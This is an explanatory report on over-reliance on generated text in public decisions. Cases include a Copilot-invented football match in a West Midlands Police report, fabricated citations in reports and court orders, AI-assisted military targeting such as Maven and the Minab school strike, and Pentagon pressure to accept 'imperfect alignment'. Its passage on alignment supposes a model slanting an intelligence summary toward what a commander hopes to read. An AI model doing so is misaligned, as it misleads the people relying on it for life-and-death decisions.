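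In October 2025 the force gave a safety committee a written report that mentioned a match between two football clubs, Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel and West Ham United of London. The match never took place, and the reference to it came from Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant. The committee was reconsidering its decision to bar Maccabi's fans from a game against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November, and it kept the ban.

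Two official inquiries reconstructed what happened. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, gave his preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), drawing on 20 interviews and about 200 documents. Members of Parliament on the Home Affairs Committee questioned the force twice and published their conclusions in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

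### From a Copilot search to a police report

Birmingham City Council was formally responsible for the ban. It took advice from its Safety Advisory Group, where councillors, council officials, police and others discuss the risks of large events. MPs found that police advice was the main reason for the decision.

The police first planned for Maccabi's fans to attend. They changed their minds after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. A British officer took notes by hand, wrote them up in an email and then threw the originals away.

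The main events of the next three weeks were:

- 7 October: Officers briefed the group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in the briefing, apart from one detail about burning flags.
- 8 October: The force asked the group to review whether away fans should attend.
- 9 October: The group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale.
- 10 October: A senior commander replied with a letter that contained false claims about Amsterdam. Some of its material came from an AI search.
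- 16 October: After another oral briefing, the group decided that there should be no away fans.
- 24 October: The group met again after heavy public criticism. It now had a longer written report from the police, which included the invented match.

According to that report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. Cooke lists this as one of eight inaccuracies. Most of the others exaggerated what Maccabi's fans had done in Amsterdam. The report claimed, for example, that they had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors about one person who ended up in a canal. He was a Maccabi supporter, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

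Not every error came from Copilot. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but the Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the figure a "professional assumption". The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam began with a Copilot query, but it did not specify all of them. Of the eight errors, Cooke traces only the West Ham match to AI.

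These mistakes were easy to check. The force could have caught the invented match by looking at a list of Maccabi's past matches, and it had already assessed Dutch reports that contradicted the story about the river. The effort of checking therefore does not explain what happened in Birmingham.

Some of the material in the report never went through the force's unit for validating intelligence, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Evidence from the force suggests that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot.

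The Safety Advisory Group had less opportunity to notice the problem, because a claim from an AI search looks like any other once it appears in a police document. Everyone who received the report could also assume that someone had already checked it. The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". MPs criticised the group for not challenging the police enough, but accepted that its members would not want to second-guess a partner's evidence.

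### The denials and the correction

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told them, "We do not use AI". This time he said an officer had looked in football intelligence systems, found nothing and "basically Googled" Maccabi's earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

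Another member of the force told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee on 12 January, six weeks after his first denial. In the letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he apologised and said he had learned of Copilot's use only the previous Friday, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate.

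The committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But people in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

A sincere denial by the head of an organisation is therefore weak evidence that its staff did not use AI. The staff themselves may not know they used it. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, quotes the lawyer James Arrowsmith, who points out that AI has crept into workplaces through search engines and browser plug-ins. An official who reads a generated answer at the top of a results page may remember it as an ordinary search. An agency would learn more about how much its staff use generated text from usage logs than from asking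 managers.

The New Arab's *UK* reports that Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford after Cooke's letter, and that he blamed a "political and media frenzy" when he announced his retirement that Friday, within days of the correction. He left with almost £60,000 (Wood, 2026, *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*).

On 19 January 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, opened an investigation into the force's planning for the match. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. A senior officer, a staff member and Guildford face allegations of gross misconduct, and two other senior officers face less serious allegations.

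The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford and the senior officer who led work on the report allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate. So the IOPC is looking at the people who were supposed to check the report as well as the person who ran the searches. It has made no findings against any of them, and the notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

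### Would the ban have happened without the invented match?

The group decided on the ban on 16 October, a week before the police submitted the report with the invented match, so the match cannot have caused the original decision. The IOPC writes that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban, but this can be true only of the decision to keep it.

The invented match matters mainly because it shows how little the report was checked. It gave little support for a ban, since the sentence Cooke quotes mentions no disorder. If Maccabi's fans really had visited London in 2023 without trouble, that would have been a reason to let them come to Birmingham.

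It is harder to say whether other AI-generated claims affected the ban. MPs identified the police's view of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point", and some claims about those events came from Copilot. The letter of 10 October reached the group's chair six days before the decision. Although officers did not repeat its errors at the meeting on 16 October, Cooke thinks false claims would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

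However, the force already preferred to exclude away fans by 8 October, before it wrote the letter. The oral briefings that led to the decision were broadly accurate. The force also had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and it wanted to avoid a repeat of the serious disorder that fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw caused in the city in 2023.

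The ban would therefore probably have happened without any generated text. But neither Cooke nor the committee gives a date for the Copilot searches. If someone ran them before 7 October, their results could have helped form the force's preference.

False text was more likely to have affected the meeting on 24 October. The chair had described it as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the group relied on the written report. An accurate report would have made Maccabi's fans look less dangerous, but it would also have included the threats against the fans, so the group might have kept the ban to protect them. The committee found no conspiracy to exclude the fans, but it could not rule out political pressure.

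Both inquiries concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. This explains the errors better than automation bias does, because the police accepted exaggerated claims from human sources as well as from Copilot, and they overlooked official Dutch documents that pointed the other way. Nothing suggests that they found the invented match convincing because a machine had produced it, so selective adherence describes their behaviour better.

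Birmingham also differs from most experiments on AI advice, in which people see a recommendation and then make a decision. The police had already decided what they wanted when the group asked for reasons. MPs wrote that this gave the force a chance to "further harden" its evidence. A language model can quickly produce material that appears to support almost any position, and someone who needs that support has little incentive to look for mistakes in it. A warning that AI makes errors might have led the police to catch the West Ham error, but they would still have exaggerated the number of Dutch officers.

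### Four other cases

The public record is thinner for three cases from 2025, and consists mostly of press reports and what the people responsible chose to disclose.

In July of that year, Australia's employment department published the consulting firm Deloitte's review of a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a language model, and repaid part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

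The department had paid for an independent review and could reasonably have expected the firm to check its references. But it did not know that the report contained generated text, so it could not ask for extra checks on that text. A public body can therefore be exposed to AI errors even if none of its own staff use AI.

In the United States, the Make America Healthy Again Commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children in May 2025. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems. Officials replaced the false citations but did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

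Other journalists found that some of the report's web addresses contained traces that OpenAI's software can leave behind. These traces suggest that someone used ChatGPT or a similar tool for at least some of the references, but they do not prove that the tool invented the seven studies.

Two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued orders that summer with serious factual errors, including false quotations. Lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. After questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said an intern in his office had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. In both cases, the court had released a draft before it went through the usual checks. Neals withdrew his ruling. Wingate replaced his with a corrected order that had the same practical effect.

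The judges' offices already had a review process that might have caught the errors, but the drafts did not go through it. The remedy is to make sure no draft can leave the office without review. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped, because they never saw the drafts.

A police case from 2026 involves more serious allegations, but much less has been established. The IOPC is investigating a detective in Derbyshire, in central England, who allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. Derbyshire Constabulary had authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that nobody entered sensitive, personal or operational data. The detective allegedly broke that condition. The force referred the case to the IOPC in June 2026 after an internal review.

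Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, writes that the detective is also under criminal investigation and that several rape convictions are under review. Nobody has brought charges. The detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in a way meant to influence charging decisions. If so, this was deliberate misuse rather than over-reliance, though the prosecutors who read the paperwork might still have relied on it too much.

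| Case | Generated output | Missed check | Decision affected | Who detected it | Correction | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | Invented match and some claims about Amsterdam | Validation by the intelligence unit | Decision to keep a ban on away fans | Journalists questioned the Amsterdam claims; MPs and inspectors examined the match | Letter of apology to MPs | Established by inquiry and admitted after denials |
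| Deloitte, Australia | Invented references and a false court quotation | Comparison with the original sources | Review of a penalty system; recommendations kept | An academic | Revised report and partial refund | Use admitted |
| Make America Healthy Again report | Citations of studies that did not exist | Looking up the studies | Federal report on children's health | Journalists | Replacement citations | Suspected |
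| Two US federal judges | Orders with false quotations and other errors | Usual review before release | Two court orders | Lawyers in the cases | One order withdrawn, one replaced | Admitted |
| Derbyshire detective | Alleged policy decisions, risk assessments and case paperwork | Not established | Possibly charging decisions; convictions under review | The force's internal review | Investigations continue | Alleged |

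In several of these cases, the organisation corrected the text but kept its conclusion. The false material may have made little difference, because the authors had better evidence or had already made up their minds. But an organisation that has published invented sources also has an interest in saying that its conclusions are sound. To test whether the false material affected the conclusion, someone would have to remove it and ask people who had not seen the original what they would conclude.

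False sources can do harm even when the conclusion still holds. Readers who find one invented reference have reason to doubt the rest, and checking them takes time. The Home Affairs Committee found that the Birmingham affair had seriously damaged trust in the police, especially among the local Jewish community. AI was only part of the reason, since the force had also failed to consult that community before recommending the ban.

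### How common are such failures?

These cases show that generated errors can pass through police forces, consulting firms and courts, even when those organisations have people whose job is to check. They do not show how often this happens. The number of failures that become public depends on three things:

known failures = documents × share with a serious error × share of those that someone exposes

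Suppose outsiders expose five bad AI-assisted documents a year. If officials issue 2,000 AI-assisted documents and outsiders expose one bad document in ten, 50 are bad, a rate of 2.5%. If officials issue 100,000 and outsiders expose one bad document in a hundred, 500 are bad, but the rate is only 0.5%. The same five scandals could therefore come from either case, and the case with the higher error rate could involve less total harm. More scandals the next year might mean that officials used AI more, or just that journalists got better at finding errors.

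The British asylum pilot measured how often a tool produced faulty summaries, but not how many of them ordinary staff would have missed. The public cases include only errors that got past staff, so nobody can compare their number with the number staff caught.

Mistakes that are easy to prove are also more likely to enter the public record. A reader can search for a cited study and find that it does not exist, and a lawyer can tell if a judge has misquoted their filing. Outsiders are much less likely to expose an omission from a generated summary, especially if the person affected never sees it.

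Suppose 100 official documents contain an invented source and another 100 leave out a crucial fact. If readers discover 30 of the invented sources but only two of the omissions, invented sources will look 15 times as common in the public record, although both are equally frequent. An agency that relied on that record might buy software to check citations and do nothing about omissions.

Publication also makes errors easier to find. Academics, journalists and opposing lawyers could read the Australian review, the American health report and the court orders. The police report in Birmingham was an internal document that leaked. Most case notes and internal briefings never reach anyone outside the office with the knowledge and motive to check them, so their errors may last longer and affect people who have little chance to object.

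Official misconduct records are also incomplete. In October 2026 the IOPC said it was running two investigations into AI-related gross misconduct but knew of other cases that police forces had handled without referring them. It also warned that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy was unclear. Misconduct cases are a poor measure of over-reliance because they can include an officer who put personal data into a chatbot but got a correct answer, and can miss one who followed every rule but accepted a wrong answer.

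Retellings of these cases also introduce errors. Jacques reports that Cooke found the chief constable had used AI to compile the false intelligence himself, but Cooke's letter contains no such finding. Thorne describes the invented match as one between Maccabi and Aston Villa, but the opponent in the police report was West Ham. Anyone counting AI failures from news stories should check the stories against official documents where these exist.

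A more useful record would start with all the AI-assisted documents in an office, including those with no known problem. Staff would note which tool they had used, and independent reviewers would compare a random sample with the original sources, looking for omissions as well as false statements. Counting both the errors staff had corrected and those that remained would show how often the tool was wrong and how often staff missed its errors.

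## What is known about AI recommendations in live military operations?

In a military operation, the sources, the AI's recommendation and the record of who approved it are usually all secret, so outsiders cannot compare them the way inspectors can compare a police report with its sources. The public evidence consists of officials' speeches, anonymous interviews and a few statements about individual strikes. It shows that American and Israeli forces have used AI to help choose targets very quickly. Officials involved in one American inquiry also say that over-reliance on AI contributed to a disastrous strike. None of it shows that text from a language model caused a strike to hit the wrong place.

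### From data to a strike

The US military calls the process of finding, approving and attacking a target the "kill chain". *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, lists its traditional participants as intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews.

Militaries can use decision-support systems at several points in this process. Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound. Software may label the vehicles in the picture, match the site with intelligence records and place it on a ranked list of targets. Staff review the list, lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander approves or rejects it. By then the target may be a single entry with a name and coordinates, and the commander may not be able to tell which parts of the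 entry came from software.

News reports often call all this software "AI", but it includes at least three types, which make different mistakes.

| Type of software | What it does | Typical mistake | How to check it | Generative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Labels objects in pictures or video | Calls a bus a missile launcher | Look at the picture | No |
| Database scoring | Rates people or places using stored records | Gives a high score because a record is wrong or old | Examine the records behind the score | No |
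| Language model | Summarises intelligence, drafts briefings, suggests priorities | Invents a fact or leaves out a doubt | Compare the text with its sources | Yes |

One system may combine all three. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a language model could summarise the entry accurately and still mislead the commander.

### What Maven does

The best-known American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon project that uses image recognition to find objects in satellite pictures and video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is a broader platform that combines more than 150 sources of data. Users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the results in one place, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

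Military units also use Maven for routine administration. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. So a statement that a unit "used Maven" doesn't show that AI chose its targets.

The image recognition is roughly 60% accurate, according to Defense Department data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). These figures describe how well the software labels objects, not how often strikes hit the right target, since people can reject a bad label.

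Supporters of Maven often cite the claim that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues repeat this claim from an earlier publication. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, said the small team had done better.

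The comparison suggests that a small staff can now process targets much faster, but it includes no error rate for either team. It also spans two decades in which sensors, networks and computers improved, so AI cannot account for the whole difference.

Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a team of 20 had to review that many, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The team size and the hourly total may not describe the same work, but they show why people could struggle to keep up.

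### Language models in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. The officials do not say what Maven contributed to each target. It may have found some targets and displayed others that analysts had identified years earlier.

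Officials also say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need eight hours to read that much. "Processing" could mean anything from making documents searchable to summarising them, so the figure does not show how much of the text went through a language model.

At least one language model played a part in the war. In March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic makes the language model Claude.

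Claude's role is less certain. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the technology, who said that data from Maven went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Another source, who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven, said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Military Times writes that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but gives no source.

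Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who also led the West Point study, described a more modest role for Claude in comments to Scientific American. She said it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. This is compatible with the other accounts, because a chatbot can influence where a missile lands without controlling it, for instance if its one-page brief leaves out an analyst's doubt about a site.

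Use also varied between services and over time. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said in March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether after a dispute over safeguards. A claim about "the AI in Maven" may therefore apply only to a particular command at a particular time. None of these accounts traces a particular strike to a language model's output.

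### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. It had not published the investigation by September, when officials involved described the findings to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* rely on the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the officials' account.

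The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still classified it as military. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances separated the school from the compound by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

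According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

Both accounts can be true, because software can work as its maker intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. If staff took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound, they made an error of omission. But the officials do not say which part of Maven's AI the staff relied on, so their account is not evidence of over-reliance on a language model.

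The strike might have happened even without AI, because the record had been wrong for years and people compiling the list by hand could have copied the same mistake. Military Times reported that former military officials blamed humans rather than AI. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan also considers outdated intelligence the more likely cause.

Speed may still have made it less likely that someone would notice the mistake. Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to several minutes. But the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack also shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, though a review might not have caught the mistake. The published details do not show how much each of these failures contributed.

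Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If that is right, Minab's record was probably not the only faulty one.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its findings do not establish whether AI contributed to the failure to verify the target.

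### An inquiry that found "no indication" of AI

Central Command has commented publicly on AI's role in an earlier strike in Iraq. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that the military had been using computer vision (image recognition) to identify possible threats. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

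A Central Command spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described, so it could not rule out the use of AI. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that they have not covered the technology used to select targets. Such assessments would be unlikely to reveal any use of AI.

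Marijan goes too far in calling al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Moore was describing the whole operation, and Central Command has not confirmed that AI helped select this target. Al-Rawi's status was also uncertain at first. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes that the original US admission did not say whether the civilian deaths occurred in Iraq or Syria, and that one source listed him among a militia's dead, although most said he belonged to no armed group. The US military later sent his family a letter of condolence.

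Better labelling might prevent this kind of uncertainty. Whitworth said in 2025 that the NGA had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. A label helps later investigators only if it stays attached when staff copy the intelligence into a target file. In Birmingham, the police report did not show the safety committee which claims had come from Copilot.

### Lavender and Gospel

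Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems have caused a related dispute over whether people really reviewed the AI's recommendations. Reports describe both systems as tools for searching and analysing intelligence data to suggest targets, not as generative AI. Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets. Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 people based on their apparent links to Hamas.

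An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes a name, the same review would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. These calculations are not evidence that anyone reviewed all 37,000 names. If the testimony is accurate, the short checks may be due as much to the number of reviewers commanders assigned as to the reviewers' trust in the software.

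Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such short reviews and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite only one source for this and do not examine the controversy further.

The confidence level used to identify fighters can greatly affect how many people are wrongly identified. Suppose, as an invented example, that software scores everyone in a population on how likely they are to be a fighter. A strict cut-off produces 10,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, while a looser one produces 30,000, of which 15% are wrong. The looser cut-off raises the number of wrong names from 500 to 4,500, and a reviewer who checks only that each score meets the cut-off will approve all of them.

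Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths they will accept in a strike. If they raise that limit, more civilians may die even when the software identifies every target correctly. Making reviewers more sceptical of AI would not change either limit.

The Israeli military replied that trained people make the targeting decisions, but this does not address how long they take or what limits they work under. A trained officer could make every decision and spend only 20 seconds on each. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need the orders in force at the time, records of how long each review took and the share of names that reviewers rejected.

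### Can more targets mean less restraint?

AI can also make a war more destructive even when no one trusts a wrong answer, according to an argument Shereshevsky developed with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike all of those targets.

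Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that produces 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. As an illustration, if each strike killed one civilian and the military gain were large enough to make this lawful, an army that attacked every target could lawfully kill 100 civilians a year using the human process and 18,250 using the AI system.

Shereshevsky states that the argument is theoretical and does not rest on empirical findings. It is based on the assumption that finding targets is what limits how many an army can hit, but a shortage of aircraft or missiles could also be a limit. A commander with a longer list of targets could also choose those that put the fewest civilians at risk. The argument is most persuasive where an army wants to hit as many targets as possible and has the weapons to do it.

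The Iran war is consistent with the argument but does not confirm it. Airwars found that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. But the American government had ordered an overwhelming attack, and might have carried one out even with slower tools. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without AI systems would cause much less destruction in intense urban wars between bitter enemies.

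One remedy he discusses is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such harm only when the target is especially valuable. Lawyers would have to agree on which targets are valuable enough, and the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders know roughly how many targets American forces struck in the first days of the Iran war, but not how many of the software's recommendations staff rejected. A total of 1,000 strikes, for example, could result from staff rejecting about 5% of 1,050 recommended targets or 80% of 5,000.

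As in civil government, the mistakes that outsiders can see are probably not typical. Journalists could establish from satellite images and the school's website that the building in Minab was a school. Showing that a destroyed warehouse never held weapons is much harder. Algorithm aversion is even harder to detect from outside, because when an officer rejects a correct recommendation, there is no strike to investigate.

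Even members of Congress have struggled to get answers. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In June senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Four months later, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

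Some of this secrecy protects soldiers, since an enemy who knew how the software recognises a missile launcher could disguise one. But a military could publish how long its staff typically spend reviewing an AI recommendation, or what share they reject, without revealing how it finds targets.

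## Does pressure to adopt AI lead institutions to accept more risk?

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior Pentagon leaders and commanders to accept some risk from AI because the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wrote this in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memo whose title uses the administration's name for the US Defense Department. The department issued it on 9 January with two related memos, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

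AI developers use "alignment" to mean both how reliably a model follows human values and intentions and the training meant to achieve this. A poorly aligned model may be capable of a task but still do something its user did not want, such as slanting an intelligence summary towards what the commander hopes to read. Even a well-aligned model can make other kinds of error, such as misreading a blurred document.

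Hegseth did not define the word. The Decoder takes it to refer to the AI systems themselves, which is the more natural reading, although in a paragraph about organisational speed it could conceivably refer to agreement between offices. He also set no limit on how much misalignment the department should tolerate, so a commander cannot tell from the sentence which risks are acceptable.

### Speed as a measure of success

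Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for seven priority projects and to report on them monthly. The projects include the GenAI.mil platform and Agent Network. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The office also ranks other AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on measures of how much people use a system and what it contributes to the mission. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

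None of the measures Hegseth named is an error rate. "Mission impact" could include the harm done by mistakes, if officials define it that way, but a measure of usage cannot. Suppose two units each produce 200 reports with GenAI.mil. The first checks every report against its sources and discards 30, while the second sends out all 200 unread. The second unit would score at least as high as the first on a usage count.

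The strategy also treats some forms of approval as obstacles. Hegseth wrote that the department must "eliminate blockers" to activities including security authorisation, testing, certification and contracting. His list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing requirements among the obstacles, though he may have meant only whatever slows testing down. If a unit waits four months to use a test site for two weeks, officials could shorten the wait or drop the test.

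A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, but not the law of war or tests that Congress requires. The department's own AI guidance is less protected, because Hegseth also told the AI office to align all of it with the memo.

Some testing has clearly continued. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the department approves each new version of Claude. The department and outside cloud companies test the model's security, give it realistic prompts, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The government did not rebut this account, but the account covers only Claude and does not show whether the 30-day deadline for fielding new models shortened the tests.

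By late 2026 the department had carried out much of the strategy's plans for adoption. GenAI.mil had well over a million users, and the Navy had repeated the trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy, as The Decoder reports. The department had also demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to its dispute with Anthropic. These developments show that the pressure was real, but an investigator would need the board's waivers and the test records to find out whether it led the department to accept more risk.

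### The case for moving fast

*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, argues that the department has used too little AI in the past. In his memo, Hegseth presents military AI as a race in which American forces must update their software faster than an enemy can adapt.

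Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a warning tool would prevent three deaths a month among soldiers and cause one through its mistakes. Testing it for six months before use would then result in 12 more deaths than using it immediately. If the tests led engineers to remove half the mistakes, the improved tool would save one more life every two months, so it would take two years of use to make up for the delay.

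But suppose the tool has a hidden fault and causes five deaths a month while preventing three. Deploying it six months early would result in a net 12 additional deaths. Someone who has not tested the tool cannot tell the two cases apart. A commander who says that delay will lead to more deaths may be right, but needs some test results to know it.

Hegseth's answer to this problem is to iterate quickly, so that "failure accelerates learning and improvement". This is sensible when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. If GenAI.mil formats a travel request wrongly, someone will complain and an engineer can fix it. But if a summary leaves out a doubt about a target, users who trust the summary will not notice the failure or report it. Over-reliance therefore weakens the method that is supposed to make early deployment safe.

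### Why two states might both deploy too soon

Rivalry can push a state to deploy early even if it judges the risks correctly. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to deploy a military AI system now or test it first. If only one deploys, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. Deploying without testing also carries an expected loss of 3 from accidents. If both deploy, their advantages cancel out and only the accident losses remain.

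| One state's result | Rival tests first | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **It deploys now** | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 |
| **It tests first** | 0 | −5 |

If the rival tests first, a state gains 2 by deploying without testing and 0 by testing. If the rival deploys without testing, the state loses 3 by doing the same and 5 by testing. Both states therefore deploy and lose 3 each, although both would have got 0 by testing first. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid it, the two states would need an agreement to test and some way to confirm that the other was keeping it. Training officials to be more sceptical would not help, because neither state has trusted its software too much.

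The result changes when accidents are more harmful. Suppose an accident causes a loss of *c*. If its rival tests first, a state gets 5 − *c* by deploying and 0 by testing. If its rival deploys, it gets −*c* by deploying and −5 by testing. Deploying is therefore better only if *c* is less than 5. If *c* is 6, a state does better by testing first whatever its rival does, so no agreement is needed.

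Governments that trust AI too much can underestimate the harm from accidents. Suppose each government would lose 6 from accidents if both deployed, but both expect to lose only 3. Both deploy, and each loses 6. With accurate test results, neither would have deployed.

A government could make this mistake by overestimating its reviewers. Suppose the software's errors would cause 6 units of harm if nobody checked them, and planners assume that human review will prevent half of it. They will expect 3 units of harm and deploy. If reviewers prevent only a tenth, the harm is 5.4 units and the state should have tested first. In this example, early deployment makes sense only if reviewers prevent more than a sixth of the harm, so a state that has never measured how much they prevent does not know whether to deploy or test first.

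Governments may also ignore harm to other people. If 4 of the 6 units of harm fall on foreign civilians and a government gives those no weight, it counts only 2 and deploys the system, even if it has made no error about the technology.

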